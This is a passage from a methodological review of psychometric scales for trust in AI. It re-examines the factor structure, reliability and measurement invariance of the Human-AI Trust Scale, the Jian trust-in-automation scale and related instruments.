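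Fixed cut-offs can also reject a correct model. Liu and colleagues simulated three-factor questionnaires with 15 items, in which few people chose the extreme answers. They fitted the correct model to each sample and recorded the CFI that only the worst 5% of samples fell below. With 250 respondents and loadings of 0.5, this threshold averaged 0.888 under one common estimation method, so the usual limit of 0.95 would reject many correct models. With 1,000 respondents and loadings of 0.8, it averaged 0.986, so a model could pass the usual limit with a CFI of 0.96 and still fit much worse than a correct one normally would. Both Liu and colleagues and *The simulation-cum-ROC approach* favour tailored cut-offs, which researchers obtain by simulating data that resemble their own study. This takes more work than using the three fixed cut-offs from 1999, which may be why those are still in use.

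Meeting even a well-chosen cut-off does not establish what the factors mean. If a researcher renamed the "belief" factor "politeness", every fit index would stay the same. A good fit also cannot show why two factors correlate, because different explanations can predict the same correlations.

### Comparing one factor with several

A model can fit the data well and still be wrong, so it helps to compare it with other models fitted to the same answers. A one-factor model is a two-factor model in which the factors correlate at exactly 1, so a researcher can test whether estimating that correlation, instead of fixing it at 1, improves the fit. If one factor were enough, chi-square would fall by more than 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

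A two-factor model fits the six invented items perfectly, with a chi-square of zero. Compared with the one-factor model, chi-square falls by 69.6 for the precise items and by 7.8 for the noisy ones. Both drops are well above the cutoff of 3.84, so the comparison detects the second factor even in the noisy answers, where all three fit indices had been acceptable with one factor.

Statistical significance is a low bar in a large sample, however, and an extra factor can be detectable without being of any use. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) tested an 11-item trust scale that Choung and colleagues had published in 2023. Its items came from theories that distinguish benevolence, integrity and competence, but Choung and colleagues had combined benevolence and integrity into "human-like trust". The later study fitted the scale both ways:

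| | Two factors | Three factors |
|---|---|---|
| CFI | 0.955 | 0.957 |
| RMSEA | 0.106 | 0.107 |
| SRMR | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Verdict | Kept | Discarded |

Splitting human-like trust in two barely improved CFI and made RMSEA slightly worse. Benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, so almost nobody who rated the AI high on one rated it low on the other. Discarding the third factor was reasonable. The remaining model doesn't fit well either, since its RMSEA is far above 0.06 and similar to that of the wrong model for the precise items. This may be partly because the first two benevolence items had more in common than their factor could explain.

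### Building the Human-AI Trust Scale

Sun and colleagues presented HAITS in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*. They thought existing questionnaires focused too much on whether an AI works and too little on its social and emotional side. They took 63 items from six published measures of trust in AI, automation, robots and other people. Two four-person focus groups and interviews with 12 people produced nine more items that the researchers could not merge with the existing ones, for a total of 72.

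They gave this pool to 1,546 adults, 759 in China and 787 in the United States. Parallel analysis supported either four or five factors, and they chose four, partly because four were simpler and easier to interpret. They removed items that loaded weakly or on several factors, which left 54, and then cut items with similar meanings until 22 remained. They had chosen that length before the survey, so the final number of items did not depend on the responses alone.

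| Factor | Items | Example | Loadings in the second survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective trust | 6 | "AI is my close friend" | 0.81 to 0.91 |
| Perceived risk | 5 | "The AI is deceptive" | 0.74 to 0.83 |
| Competence trust | 6 | "The AI is reliable" | 0.57 to 0.80 |
| Benevolence and integrity | 5 | The AI would not think the respondent's worries silly | 0.58 to 0.78 |

Together the four factors account for 56.7% of the variance in the first survey. Before rotation, the largest accounts for 41.5% and the smallest for 2.8%. The answers to all 22 items therefore have a lot in common, and the evidence for a fourth factor is weaker than the total suggests.

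For the confirmatory test, Sun and colleagues surveyed another 1,426 adults, 700 in China and 726 in the United States. The four-factor model had a CFI of 0.956, an RMSEA of 0.055 and an SRMR of 0.045. These values meet both Hu and Bentler's cut-offs and the looser ones Sun and colleagues had adopted (0.90 for CFI and 0.07 for RMSEA). A network analysis of the kind described in the previous section also yielded four groups.

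This result is respectable but not perfect. Liu and colleagues simulated surveys of 1,000 respondents using the same estimation method, and on average only the worst 5% of correct models had a CFI below about 0.98 or an RMSEA above about 0.02. Their simulated questionnaires were shorter, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the four factors don't fully account for the answers. Sun and colleagues also report these indices only for the four-factor model, not for a three-factor or five-factor alternative. A five-factor comparison would have been informative, since the first survey had not settled whether there were four factors or five. They then compared the two countries, sorted users into six profiles and correlated a total score with how people use AI.

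### What the items cover

One of the 22 items, "I can trust the information presented to me by AI", comes close to measuring epistemic trust. It is nearly the same as the statement Kim and colleagues used in their experiments with advisers and technicians. HAITS places it under competence trust, alongside items about whether the AI is reliable, does its job well and works quickly.

This item had the lowest loading of the six competence items in the first survey (0.54) and the highest in the second (0.80). The change is probably mostly due to the method, though the samples also differ. The exploratory analysis let the item load on all four factors. Its loading on competence alone corresponds to 29% of the variation in the answers (0.54²), while the four factors together account for 64%. Much of the explained variation therefore reflects what the item shared with the other factors, or what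 the factors shared with one another. The confirmatory model allowed the item to load only on competence, so that single loading had to account for all of the overlap. Whether people trust an AI's information seems to depend on more than how competent they think it is.

Even in the confirmatory model, competence leaves 35% of the variation in this item unexplained. Some of this is random error, and some may be a willingness to believe the AI that differs from a good opinion of its performance. The two cannot be separated with a single item. Averaging the six competence items also gives this item the same weight as the one about speed.

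The name "benevolence and integrity" also deserves some caution. The five items are about confiding in the AI, talking freely to it, and expecting it not to criticise the respondent in front of others, think her worries silly or knowingly harm her organisation. Sun and colleagues interpret the factor as institutional trust, the sense that using such technology is normal and that safeguards exist. But none of the items mentions a law, a regulator or the company that runs the system, and someone who would happily confide in a chatbot may have no opinion about these.

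### Alpha and omega

The most common estimate of reliability is Cronbach's alpha. *Thinking thrice about sum scores*, which points out that Louis Guttman derived it before Lee Cronbach did, gives the general formula for a scale of p items:

alpha = p ÷ (p − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

When items vary together, the total varies much more than the items do separately, and alpha is high. If every item has the same variance, the formula becomes the one from earlier sections, which is based on the average correlation.

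Alpha assumes that all items load equally on the factor, as *Mental Health and Well-being Measures for Mean Comparison and Screening in Adolescents* explains, whereas omega allows the loadings to differ. For a single factor whose items have unrelated errors,

omega = (sum of loadings)² ÷ ((sum of loadings)² + sum of (1 − loading²)).

The squared sum of the loadings is the part of the total score's variance that comes from the factor. For each item, 1 − loading² is the part of the variance that the factor does not explain. When loadings are unequal, alpha is usually a little lower than omega.

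The average variance extracted (AVE) is simpler:

AVE = sum of squared loadings ÷ number of items.

Researchers usually want an AVE of at least 0.50, which means the factor explains, on average, at least half of the variance in each item. Adding items raises omega, because errors partly cancel out in a longer total, but it raises AVE only if the new items are better than the existing ones. A long scale of mediocre items can therefore have a good omega even when its AVE is below 0.50.

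### Recalculating the figures for HAITS

The five benevolence and integrity items load at 0.777, 0.728, 0.581, 0.617 and 0.679. These add up to 3.382, which is 11.44 when squared. The squared loadings add up to 2.313, leaving 5 − 2.313 = 2.687 unexplained. So

omega = 11.44 ÷ (11.44 + 2.687) = 0.810

AVE = 2.313 ÷ 5 = 0.463.

Sun and colleagues report 0.969 and 0.589. The same calculation for the other factors agrees with their figures only for affective trust:

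| Factor | Omega, reported | Omega, recalculated | Alpha, reported | AVE, reported | AVE, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affective trust | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.942 | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| Perceived risk | 0.959 | 0.891 | 0.890 | 0.683 | 0.621 |
| Competence trust | 0.966 | 0.866 | 0.862 | 0.626 | 0.522 |
| Benevolence and integrity | 0.969 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.589 | 0.463 |

The wrong figures were calculated from running totals, probably because somebody forgot to restart the sum at each new factor. Pooling the 11 affective trust and perceived risk items as one factor gives 0.959 and 0.683, exactly the figures reported for perceived risk. Adding the competence items gives 0.966 and 0.626, and adding the last five items gives 0.969 and 0.589. The alphas in another table of the same article support the recalculated values, since each is within 0.004 of the recalculated omega.

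The mistake has limited consequences. Sun and colleagues wrote that every omega was above 0.90, which is true only of affective trust, but all four are above the minimum of 0.70 that they had set. However, the benevolence and integrity factor now falls short of the usual standard for AVE, which was not among their stated criteria, because more than half of the variation in its items comes from something other than the factor. The published table also makes this factor's score look like the most reliable of the four, when it is the least reliable.

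### High alpha with two dimensions

Pooling items from different factors can easily produce a high reliability. Treating all 22 HAITS items as a single factor gave 0.969, higher than the omega of any factor on its own.

Take a simpler case of ten items, five about believing a chatbot and five about feeling close to it, correlating at 0.6 within each set and 0.2 between sets. If every item has a variance of 1, the item variances add up to 10. Twenty pairs of items are within sets and 25 between them, so the variance of the total is 10 + 2 × (20 × 0.6 + 25 × 0.2) = 44, and

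alpha = 10 ÷ 9 × (1 − 10 ÷ 44) = 0.86.

Most researchers would call that good, although the items plainly form two sets. Alpha would still be 0.78 if the two sets were uncorrelated, and it would be 0.89 if each of the uncorrelated sets had ten items.

*Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* says that consistency between items is necessary but not sufficient for a single dimension. People still treat a high alpha as proof of one. For example, *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research* quotes a study that concluded from alphas of 0.90 to 0.92 that its questionnaire measured one construct. The reliance scale in *Beyond AI Literacy* is a counterexample from AI research. Its overall alpha is 0.84, but it has four factors, including thoughtless use and reflective use.

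If the two factors in the ten-item example account for everything the items share, each item has an error variance of 0.4, so only 4 of the 44 units of variance in the total are error. The total's reliability is then 40 ÷ 44 = 0.91, so alpha underestimates it. People would get much the same total if they answered again, but that total would mix two attitudes.

Switching to omega does not solve this problem. *A tutorial on Bayesian single-test reliability analysis with JASP* warns that the usual, single-factor version approximates reliability only if a one-factor model is acceptable for the data. A researcher therefore has to determine the number of factors before interpreting a score's reliability.

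### Testing whether factors are distinct

Two factors can fit the answers better than one and still be nearly the same thing. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) checks for this by dividing the average correlation between items of different factors by the average correlation between items of the same factor. Each factor has its own average, so the denominator is the geometric mean of the two. A ratio near 1 means that items from different factors correlate almost as strongly as items from the same factor.

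The closest pair in HAITS is competence trust with benevolence and integrity. The published loadings imply average correlations of about 0.51 within competence and 0.46 within benevolence and integrity. The two factors correlate at 0.662, which implies an average of 0.32 between their items. The ratio is then

0.32 ÷ √(0.51 × 0.46) = 0.66.

Sun and colleagues calculated it from the actual answers and got 0.633, so even this pair is well below the limit of 0.80 they had set.

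The Fornell-Larcker test, which *The persuasive power of large language models* used to discard its third factor, compares a factor's links to its own items with its links to other factors. The square root of a factor's AVE should be higher than its correlation with any other factor. Benevolence and integrity failed in that study because their correlation of 0.966 was higher than either square root (0.814 and 0.899). HAITS gives these results with the recalculated AVEs:

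| Factor | Square root of AVE | Highest correlation with another factor |
|---|---|---|
| Affective trust | 0.857 | 0.631 |
| Perceived risk | 0.788 | 0.600 |
| Competence trust | 0.723 | 0.662 |
| Benevolence and integrity | 0.680 | 0.662 |

All four factors pass, but benevolence and integrity passes by only 0.018. The arithmetic error matters here, because the reported AVE of 0.589 would give a square root of 0.767 and a margin of 0.105. Sun and colleagues give an interval of 0.617 to 0.715 for the correlation, so this factor might not pass in another sample.

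Competence and benevolence can still be different attitudes, since with a correlation of 0.66 people can score high on one and low on the other. The margin is narrow mostly because the items are weak. Better items about the AI's goodwill would raise the AVE, and the factor might then pass easily at the same correlation.

The tests can also contradict a model comparison. For the precise version of the six invented items, the improvement in chi-square was overwhelming evidence for two factors. Yet the HTMT is 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83, above the limit that Sun and colleagues used, and the square root of the AVE is 0.775, below the correlation of 0.83 between the factors. Belief and closeness are separate in this example, but they overlap so much that scoring them separately may add little. Whether to do so depends on the study. A researcher who wants to know whether friendly chatbots make people more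 credulous has to score belief and closeness separately, however closely they correlate.

The Trust-In-LLMs Index does worse than HAITS on the Fornell-Larcker test. Its closeness and reliance factors have three items each and reliabilities of 0.89 and 0.78, which imply average inter-item correlations of about 0.73 and 0.54. If the items load about equally, these are also the AVEs, and their square roots are 0.85 and 0.74. Both are well below the correlation of 0.94 between the two factors, so the test does not support treating closeness and reliance as two kinds of trust.

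## Testing whether distrust is separate from low trust

A low score on a trust questionnaire can mean that a person expects a chatbot to mislead her, or that she has no opinion of it yet. Some researchers think distrust is the low end of trust. Others think it is a separate expectation of harm, which a person can hold alongside trust. One popular trust scale contains statements about both trust and distrust, and in 2025 two teams that tested it on AI gave opposite advice on how to score it.

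### What each position predicts

Schoorman, Mayer and Davis argued in 2007 that trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single dimension. According to Scharowski and Perrig's *Distrust in (X)AI* (2023), they saw little value in treating opposites as separate concepts and objected that researchers who studied distrust had merely reversed the items used to measure trust.

*Trust and Distrust* (Lewicki, McAllister and Bies, 1998) proposed that people can trust and distrust the same party at the same time. *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006), a later review, describes trust on this view as confident positive expectations and distrust as confident negative ones. Both start low when a person knows nothing about the other party, and she can gain reasons for both as she learns more.

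The two positions lead to different predictions:

| | One dimension | Two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between trust and distrust, without measurement error | −1 | Weaker than −1 |
| People who score high on both, or low on both | Only through error | Possible |
| Causes and effects | Whatever raises one lowers the other equally | Some affect one more than the other |

Trust and distrust can be separate attitudes and still be negatively correlated. When a chatbot invents a court case, a lawyer has less reason to trust it and more reason to distrust it, so the two attitudes would often move in opposite directions.

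Trust and distrust could also be separate things that rarely occur together. For *Trust and distrust: Polar opposites, or independent but co-existing?*, Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill (2014) gave 56 people in two organisations a card-sorting task and interviewed them. The card sort gave little evidence that the two coexist. In the interviews, however, people described trust and distrust as involving different expectations and showing in different ways.

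Many apparent cases of trust and distrust coexisting involve two different tasks. Scharowski and Perrig give the example of someone who trusts ChatGPT to write an email but not to play chess. Those who see trust and distrust as ends of a single scale can reply that this person has one attitude to ChatGPT's emails and another to its chess, each with its own place on that scale. A better example would be someone who both trusts and distrusts the same chatbot on the same subject.

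Studies outside AI give some support to the idea that trust and distrust have different causes and effects. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of research on trust in AI, cites a study of websites in which the two had different causes, and a study of workplace software in which they influenced different outcomes. But Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki (2017) thought the evidence on distrust in organisations lacked coherence.

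### A scale made from words

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published their Trust in Automation scale in 2000. It is older than Körber's questionnaire of nearly the same name, and this section calls it the Jian scale. Respondents rate 12 statements about a system from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely):

| Distrust (items 1 to 5) | Trust (items 6 to 12) |
|---|---|
| The system is deceptive. | The respondent is confident in the system. |
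| It behaves in an underhanded way. | It provides security. |
| The respondent is suspicious of its intent, action or output. | It has integrity. |
| The respondent is wary of it. | It is dependable. |
| Its action will be harmful. | It is reliable. |
| | The respondent can trust it. |
| | The respondent is familiar with it. |

To get a single score, researchers reverse-score the five distrust items and average all 12.

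The case for a single score came from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), in which 120 students rated how closely 96 words, such as "honesty" and "betray", were related to trust or to distrust. Across the words, the average ratings for trust and distrust correlated at about −0.95, whether the students were thinking of people, machines or trust in general. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites and do not need separate scales.

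But this correlation is about the meanings of words. None of the students rated an actual system, and each rated the words for trust or for distrust, not both, so the data cannot show whether one person can feel both towards the same machine. "Love" and "hate" would probably produce a similar correlation, although people sometimes feel both for the same person.

Jian and colleagues then had 30 other people, ten of them thinking of machines, rate how similar 30 of the words were. The researchers sorted the words into 12 small groups and wrote a statement for each. "Cruel" and "harm", for example, became the statement about harmful action. More broadly, the words formed two large groups, one for trust and one for distrust. An expert review, the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), notes that it is unclear whether anyone tested the finished statements during development.

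### Two tests with AI

In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) tested the scale in an experiment with 1,485 American adults. They preregistered it, recording their plans and predictions in advance. Each participant watched one video of a chatbot and one of an automated car. One of the two systems worked well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered easy questions correctly, while the bad one made mistakes such as saying 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, participants rated the AI on all 12 items.

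*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) used written stories. In its first study, 270 Americans read about an AI system that had performed either well or badly: a self-driving car, a medical app or an assistant that recommends phone plans. An exploratory analysis suggested two factors, with the trust items on one and four of the distrust items on the other. The item about being wary loaded on both (0.40 on distrust and 0.48 on trust), which fits the earlier suggestion that caution may differ from distrust.

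In the second study, another 270 people read about systems that differed in honesty. The dishonest phone assistant, for example, listed sponsored plans first without disclosing that they were sponsored. In their confirmatory analysis, McGrath and colleagues compared only two versions of the two-factor model, which differed in where they placed the wariness item.

| Study and model | CFI | RMSEA |
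|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, one factor | 0.887 | 0.157 |
| Scharowski and colleagues, two factors | 0.952 | 0.103 |
| McGrath and colleagues, two factors, wariness with distrust | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| McGrath and colleagues, two factors, wariness with trust | 0.94 | 0.11 |

Both studies found that the trust and distrust items form separate groups. Only Scharowski and colleagues tested whether two factors fit better than one, and they fit much better. But every two-factor model in the table has an RMSEA above the usual limit of 0.06, so splitting trust from distrust does not fully explain the answers.

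The teams drew different conclusions. Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against reversing the distrust items or combining all 12 items into one score, and recommend averaging the trust items and the distrust items separately. McGrath and colleagues kept the total score, arguing that its high reliability (0.94) suggests the items measure a similar construct. This argument is weak because a scale with two dimensions can easily have a high alpha, as the previous section showed.

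McGrath and colleagues also made a three-item version for studies that measure trust repeatedly. Its items cover whether the respondent is confident in the AI, considers it reliable, and can trust it. In a third study, 182 people read about a good or a bad phone assistant and answered either the full scale or the short one. The good assistant scored 1.60 points higher than the bad one on the full scale and 2.56 points higher on the short scale, so the short version was at least as sensitive to performance in this test.

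However, all three items in the short scale are about trust, so if distrust is separate, the scale misses it completely. McGrath and colleagues were likely to end up with only trust items because they favoured items that correlated strongly with the total, and seven of the 12 items in the total are about trust. The short scale's alpha of 0.97 also implies that its items correlate with each other at about 0.92, so they measure nearly the same thing.

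### How a habit of agreeing can split one attitude

Both teams acknowledge that the two factors might come from how the items are worded. On the Jian scale, a high rating on any trust item is favourable to the AI, and a high rating on any distrust item is unfavourable. Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which raises both scores.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Let T be a person's trust, with a variance of 1, and assume that distrust is exactly its reverse, −T. Let A be her habit of agreeing, which has a variance of 0.5 and is unrelated to her trust. The questionnaire then gives

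trust score = T + A

distrust score = −T + A.

The variance of each score is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The trust parts contribute −1 to the covariance between the scores and the habit contributes +0.5, so the covariance is −0.5 and the correlation is

−0.5 ÷ 1.5 = −0.33.

Without the habit, the correlation would be −1. A factor analysis of answers affected by the habit would find two factors, and both scores could be very reliable, even though people have only one attitude to the AI.

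In this example, following the advice to keep the scores apart would make the measurement worse. If we subtract the distrust score from the trust score and halve the result, the habit cancels out:

((T + A) − (−T + A)) ÷ 2 = T.

The trust score alone correlates with true trust at only 0.82. The usual average of all 12 Jian scale items removes most of the effect of respondents' habit of agreeing with items, but not all of it, because the scale has seven trust items and only five distrust items. Weighting the two sets equally would remove the effect completely.

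Respondents can also produce this result without agreeing with everything. Scharowski and Perrig cite a study which found that careless answers from 10% of respondents can distort a scale's factors. Some people notice a pattern in the first few items and then stop reading carefully. Careful people can also give similar answers to opposite statements. Someone with no strong opinion may choose the middle of the scale for both "reliable" and "deceptive", and others may not see two words as the opposites the researcher intended.

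Careless answering seems unlikely to explain the 2025 results of Scharowski and colleagues, who excluded only 15 of 1,500 participants for failing attention checks or saying their own answers were poor. However, such checks do not detect a habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content.

Item order is a further complication because the original questionnaire puts all five distrust items first. A group of items can therefore share a subject, a direction of wording and a place on the page. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found that the original scale biases ratings in a positive direction.

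### What the experiment shows about the two explanations

In the experiment by Scharowski and colleagues, trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, or about −0.77 after allowing for random error. Both figures are clearly weaker than −1, but they combine answers to all four videos. Bad behaviour by the AI lowered trust and raised distrust, which pushed the correlation towards −1. The published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video, or roughly −0.55 after allowing for random error.

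That looks like good evidence for two attitudes, but a fairly weak habit of agreeing could produce the same figure. If trust has a variance of 1, the habit needs a variance of only 0.29:

(−1 + 0.29) ÷ (1 + 0.29) = −0.55.

Nobody measured this habit in the experiment, so we do not know whether it was that strong.

The effects of the AI's behaviour are what a single dimension would predict. These are the average scores:

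| | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, right answers | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot, wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Change | −2.57 | +2.50 |
| Car, safe | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car, unsafe | 2.06 | 4.95 |
| Change | −2.04 | +2.05 |

Trust and distrust changed by almost exactly the same amount in opposite directions. Someone who thinks they are separate dimensions could fairly reply that such blatant failures would affect both, but that subtler ones might not.

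Scharowski and colleagues put more weight on emotions. Participants rated how strongly they had felt various positive and negative emotions during each video. If distrust were just reversed trust, each kind of emotion should correlate equally strongly with both scores, with opposite signs. The actual correlations differed in size:

| | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions | 0.41 | −0.17 |
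| Negative emotions | −0.32 | 0.46 |

They take this as a sign that trust and distrust are distinct. But people rated their emotions from "very slightly or not at all" to "extremely", so a habit of choosing high numbers would raise these scores too. If positive emotions really correlated at 0.29 with trust and −0.29 with distrust, and the habit added 0.12 to both correlations, the results would be the observed 0.41 and −0.17. For negative emotions, true correlations of −0.39 and 0.39, plus 0.07 each, would give the observed −0.32 and 0.46. The emotion ratings therefore fit either explanation.

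Scharowski and colleagues argue that theory justifies the distinction even if wording contributed to it. Theory is a good reason to look for two attitudes, but these data would look much the same if there were only one.

### Tests that could settle the question

The most direct test is to write favourable and unfavourable statements about both trust and expected harm. Here are four invented ones:

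| | Favourable to the AI | Unfavourable to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | I am confident in the AI's answers. | I lack confidence in the AI's answers. |
| Expected harm | The AI is honest with me. | The AI tries to deceive me. |

With several items of each kind, the answers should group by row if trust and distrust are separate, and by column if the split comes from wording. Subtracting one column from the other within each row also cancels out the habit of agreeing. In the worked example, the correlation between trust and distrust would then return to −1. If it stayed well short of −1 after allowing for random error, a habit of agreeing could not explain the gap.

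Neither validation study included this test, because both used Jian's items. Other scales have the same weakness. TAIGHA's distrust items are all unfavourable to the AI, and the perceived-risk factor in the Human-AI Trust Scale has a statement about deception almost identical to the Jian scale's.

Researchers can also add a wording factor to the model, so that every item loads on a single trust factor, positively or negatively, and on a factor for the habit of agreeing. Neither team reported such a model, and it would have done little to settle the question for the Jian scale, because any two correlated factors can be rewritten as one factor for their difference and another for their sum. In the worked example, half the difference between the scores is T and half the sum is A. "Trust and distrust" and "trust and a habit of agreeing" are therefore two descriptions of the same correlations,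 like the factors before and after rotation. To tell them apart, a researcher needs balanced items or a separate measure of the habit, such as how often people agree with opposite statements on unrelated subjects.

Another test is whether trust and distrust have different causes, and McGrath and colleagues came close to running it. Some of their stories were about poor performance and others about dishonesty. If distrust is a separate expectation of harm, a phone assistant that secretly promotes sponsored plans should mainly raise distrust, while one that honestly recommends a plan with poor reception should mainly lower trust. If trust and distrust are a single dimension, the ratio of the change in trust to the change in distrust should be the same for both failures. McGrath and colleagues reported only total scores for the full scale, so readers cannot tell from the article which happened,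 but the data are public and other researchers could check.

If distrust predicted something that trust did not, that would also be evidence that distrust is separate from low trust. McGrath and colleagues asked people whether they would follow the system's recommendation. After reverse scoring, answers to the distrust items correlated with this intention at between 0.31 and 0.80, depending on the item and the study. Answers to the three short-scale trust items correlated with it at between 0.71 and 0.92. Distrust may matter less for intentions. However, the intention questions, like the trust items, were all favourable to the AI, so a habit of agreeing would strengthen their correlation with trust and weaken their correlation with reversed distrust. Recording whether people followed the advice would avoid this problem.

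## Comparing groups and countries

A habit of agreeing can also make one country look more trusting than another. If Chinese and American users trust chatbots equally but one group tends to choose higher numbers on questionnaires, that group's average trust score will be higher. A translated word can cause a similar difference on a single item. Researchers therefore look for evidence of measurement invariance, meaning that a scale works the same way in different groups, so that their scores can be compared.

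Psychologists usually compare groups without testing for measurement invariance. In *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues (2025) examined 929 comparisons from 96 articles and found that only 4% included an invariance test. They then ran 174 tests of their own, and only 26% supported comparing averages.

### Structure, loadings and intercepts

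Earlier sections described an answer as a loading times trust, plus error. That was enough for studying correlations, but comparing averages requires one more term:

answer = intercept + loading × trust + error.

*Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* defines an item's intercept as the answer expected from someone with an average level of the attribute. If two equally trusting groups answer an item differently on average, its intercept differs between them.

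Researchers test for invariance in steps, requiring more of the model to be equal across groups each time. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, list what each step permits:

| Level | What is equal across groups | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How trust relates to other things, in unstandardised units |
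| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Also average trust |
| Strict | Also the error variances | Nothing further |

Loadings affect comparisons of how trust relates to other variables, because they determine how much an answer changes when trust changes. If an item loads at 0.8 in one country and 0.4 in another, the same increase in trust raises the answer twice as much in the first country. Experience with chatbots could then appear to affect trust twice as strongly there.

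At each step, the researcher checks how much worse the model fits after the new restriction. Most researchers accept the restriction if CFI falls by no more than about 0.01.

### How one item can shift an average

Suppose people in two countries trust chatbots equally and answer five items. In country A, every item averages 3. In country B, four items average 3, but the fifth averages 4 because its translation sounds milder. The scale means are

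country A: (3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3) ÷ 5 = 3.0

country B: (3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 4) ÷ 5 = 3.2.

The difference of 0.2 has nothing to do with trust, and a large sample does not remove it. With 700 people per country and a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.8 × √(2 ÷ 700) = 0.043, so the result would be highly significant. The odd item can also hide a real difference. If people in country B trusted chatbots less and therefore scored 0.2 lower on every item, both countries would average exactly 3.0.

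A partial invariance model handles this by letting the fifth item have a different intercept in each country. It estimates the difference in trust from the other four items and correctly finds none. However, the same answers would fit if people in country B trusted chatbots more and the other four items all understated their trust. Researchers prefer the first explanation because it requires one exception instead of four. If half the items differed, there would be no majority to rely on.

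*Why full partial or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite* (2023) goes further and argues that groups can be compared validly without invariance. When items behave differently across groups, the difference between the groups can be defined in more than one way, and the article argues that there is no good reason to prefer partial invariance over competing methods. This is a fair point about definitions. If the fifth item asks about medical answers, and people in country B do believe chatbots more about medicine, a researcher may want to keep that difference in the score. But she should then report that it comes from one item, and she can only know that by checking whether the items behave the same way in each group.

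Invariance tests can also miss a bias that affects all items equally. If everyone in country B answered all five items half a point too high, and the items had equal loadings, the whole shift would appear in the model as greater trust. The scale would pass the test for equal intercepts even though the comparison between countries was wrong.

### China and the United States

*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* reports these tests for the Human-AI Trust Scale (HAITS), using data from its second survey. The four-factor structure and the loadings held across the two countries. Only some of the intercepts did, so Sun and colleagues let the rest vary between countries. The article's conclusion that the scale showed invariance across cultures is therefore too strong.

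If loadings are equal, researchers can test whether, for example, an extra hour of use goes with the same increase in trust in both countries. Comparing average trust is harder. Leitgöb and colleagues cite earlier recommendations that two items with equal loadings and intercepts may be enough to compare a factor's average. Some later studies found that two items were not enough, but a detailed 2019 simulation found that they were enough under various conditions. Either way, the averages must be estimated with a model that allows for the unequal intercepts.

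A comparison of groups that relies on partial invariance should not use the plain average of the answers, which is what most users of a questionnaire would calculate. *Analyzing Observed Composite Differences Across Groups* reports simulations in which one or two items had unequal loadings or intercepts. Unequal loadings had little effect on the difference between scale averages, but unequal intercepts distorted it substantially. *Are Factor Scores Measurement Invariant?* warns that individual scores calculated from the partial invariance model may not be comparable either.

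If a Chinese sample averages 0.2 points higher than an American one on competence trust, a researcher can't conclude from this alone that the Chinese respondents trust AI more. She would first need to know which intercepts differ, in which direction and by how much.

### Men and women in a scale for distance learners

HAITS did better across gender, with acceptable results on all the invariance tests. Men and women did not differ significantly in trust. Briones-Llamoctanta and colleagues, however, found equal loadings but only partly equal intercepts for men and women on their emotional trust scale.

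In *Trust in AI*, Üstün, Yavuz and colleagues developed a scale for distance learners at Anadolu University in Turkey. A total of 837 students took part: 412 in the exploratory analysis, 307 in the confirmatory analysis and 118 in a final group who answered the finished scale. Thirteen experts and two rounds of factor analysis reduced 47 draft items to 21, in five factors:

| Factor | Items | Example |
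|---|---|---|
| Perceived justice | 3 | AI responds without bias. |
| Perceived benefit and usability | 7 | The student enjoys using AI. |
| Perceived trust | 4 | The student trusts AI's responses. |
| Ethics and data privacy | 3 | AI avoids misusing user data. |
| Anthropomorphism | 4 | AI uses human-like humour. |

Üstün and colleagues report in their abstract that the loadings were equal for men and women and that trust did not differ by gender. They treat the equal loadings as justification for comparing the two groups' average scores, but this comparison also requires equal intercepts, which they do not report testing.

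Their final step is called strict invariance, which would normally include equal intercepts. The degrees of freedom show that it did not. Every parameter that a researcher sets equal across two groups adds one degree of freedom, and the reported steps add 55 in total:

- 16 for the loadings (21 items, minus one fixed loading for each of the five factors)
- 15 for the variances of the five factors and the covariances between them
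- 24 for the 21 error variances and three links between errors.

That accounts for all 55. Equal intercepts would have added another 16.

The starting model's degrees of freedom are also puzzling. The model for a single group had 176, so fitting it to men and women should give 352, but the table lists 916. *Degrees of Freedom in Multigroup Confirmatory Factor Analyses* reports similar mismatches in about a quarter of the articles it covers. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, even the finding of equal loadings is uncertain.

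The gender comparison used the total scores of the last group, 46 men and 72 women. Men averaged 66.95 and women 67.38 on a scale from 21 to 105. With so few people, the 95% interval for the difference runs from women scoring about 5 points lower than men to about 6 points higher, or up to roughly 0.4 standard deviations either way, so the study cannot rule out a modest difference. Nearly equal averages also don't confirm that the scale is free of gender bias, although the article claims they do, because bias can cancel out a real difference, as in the example with two countries.

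### Sorting people into profiles

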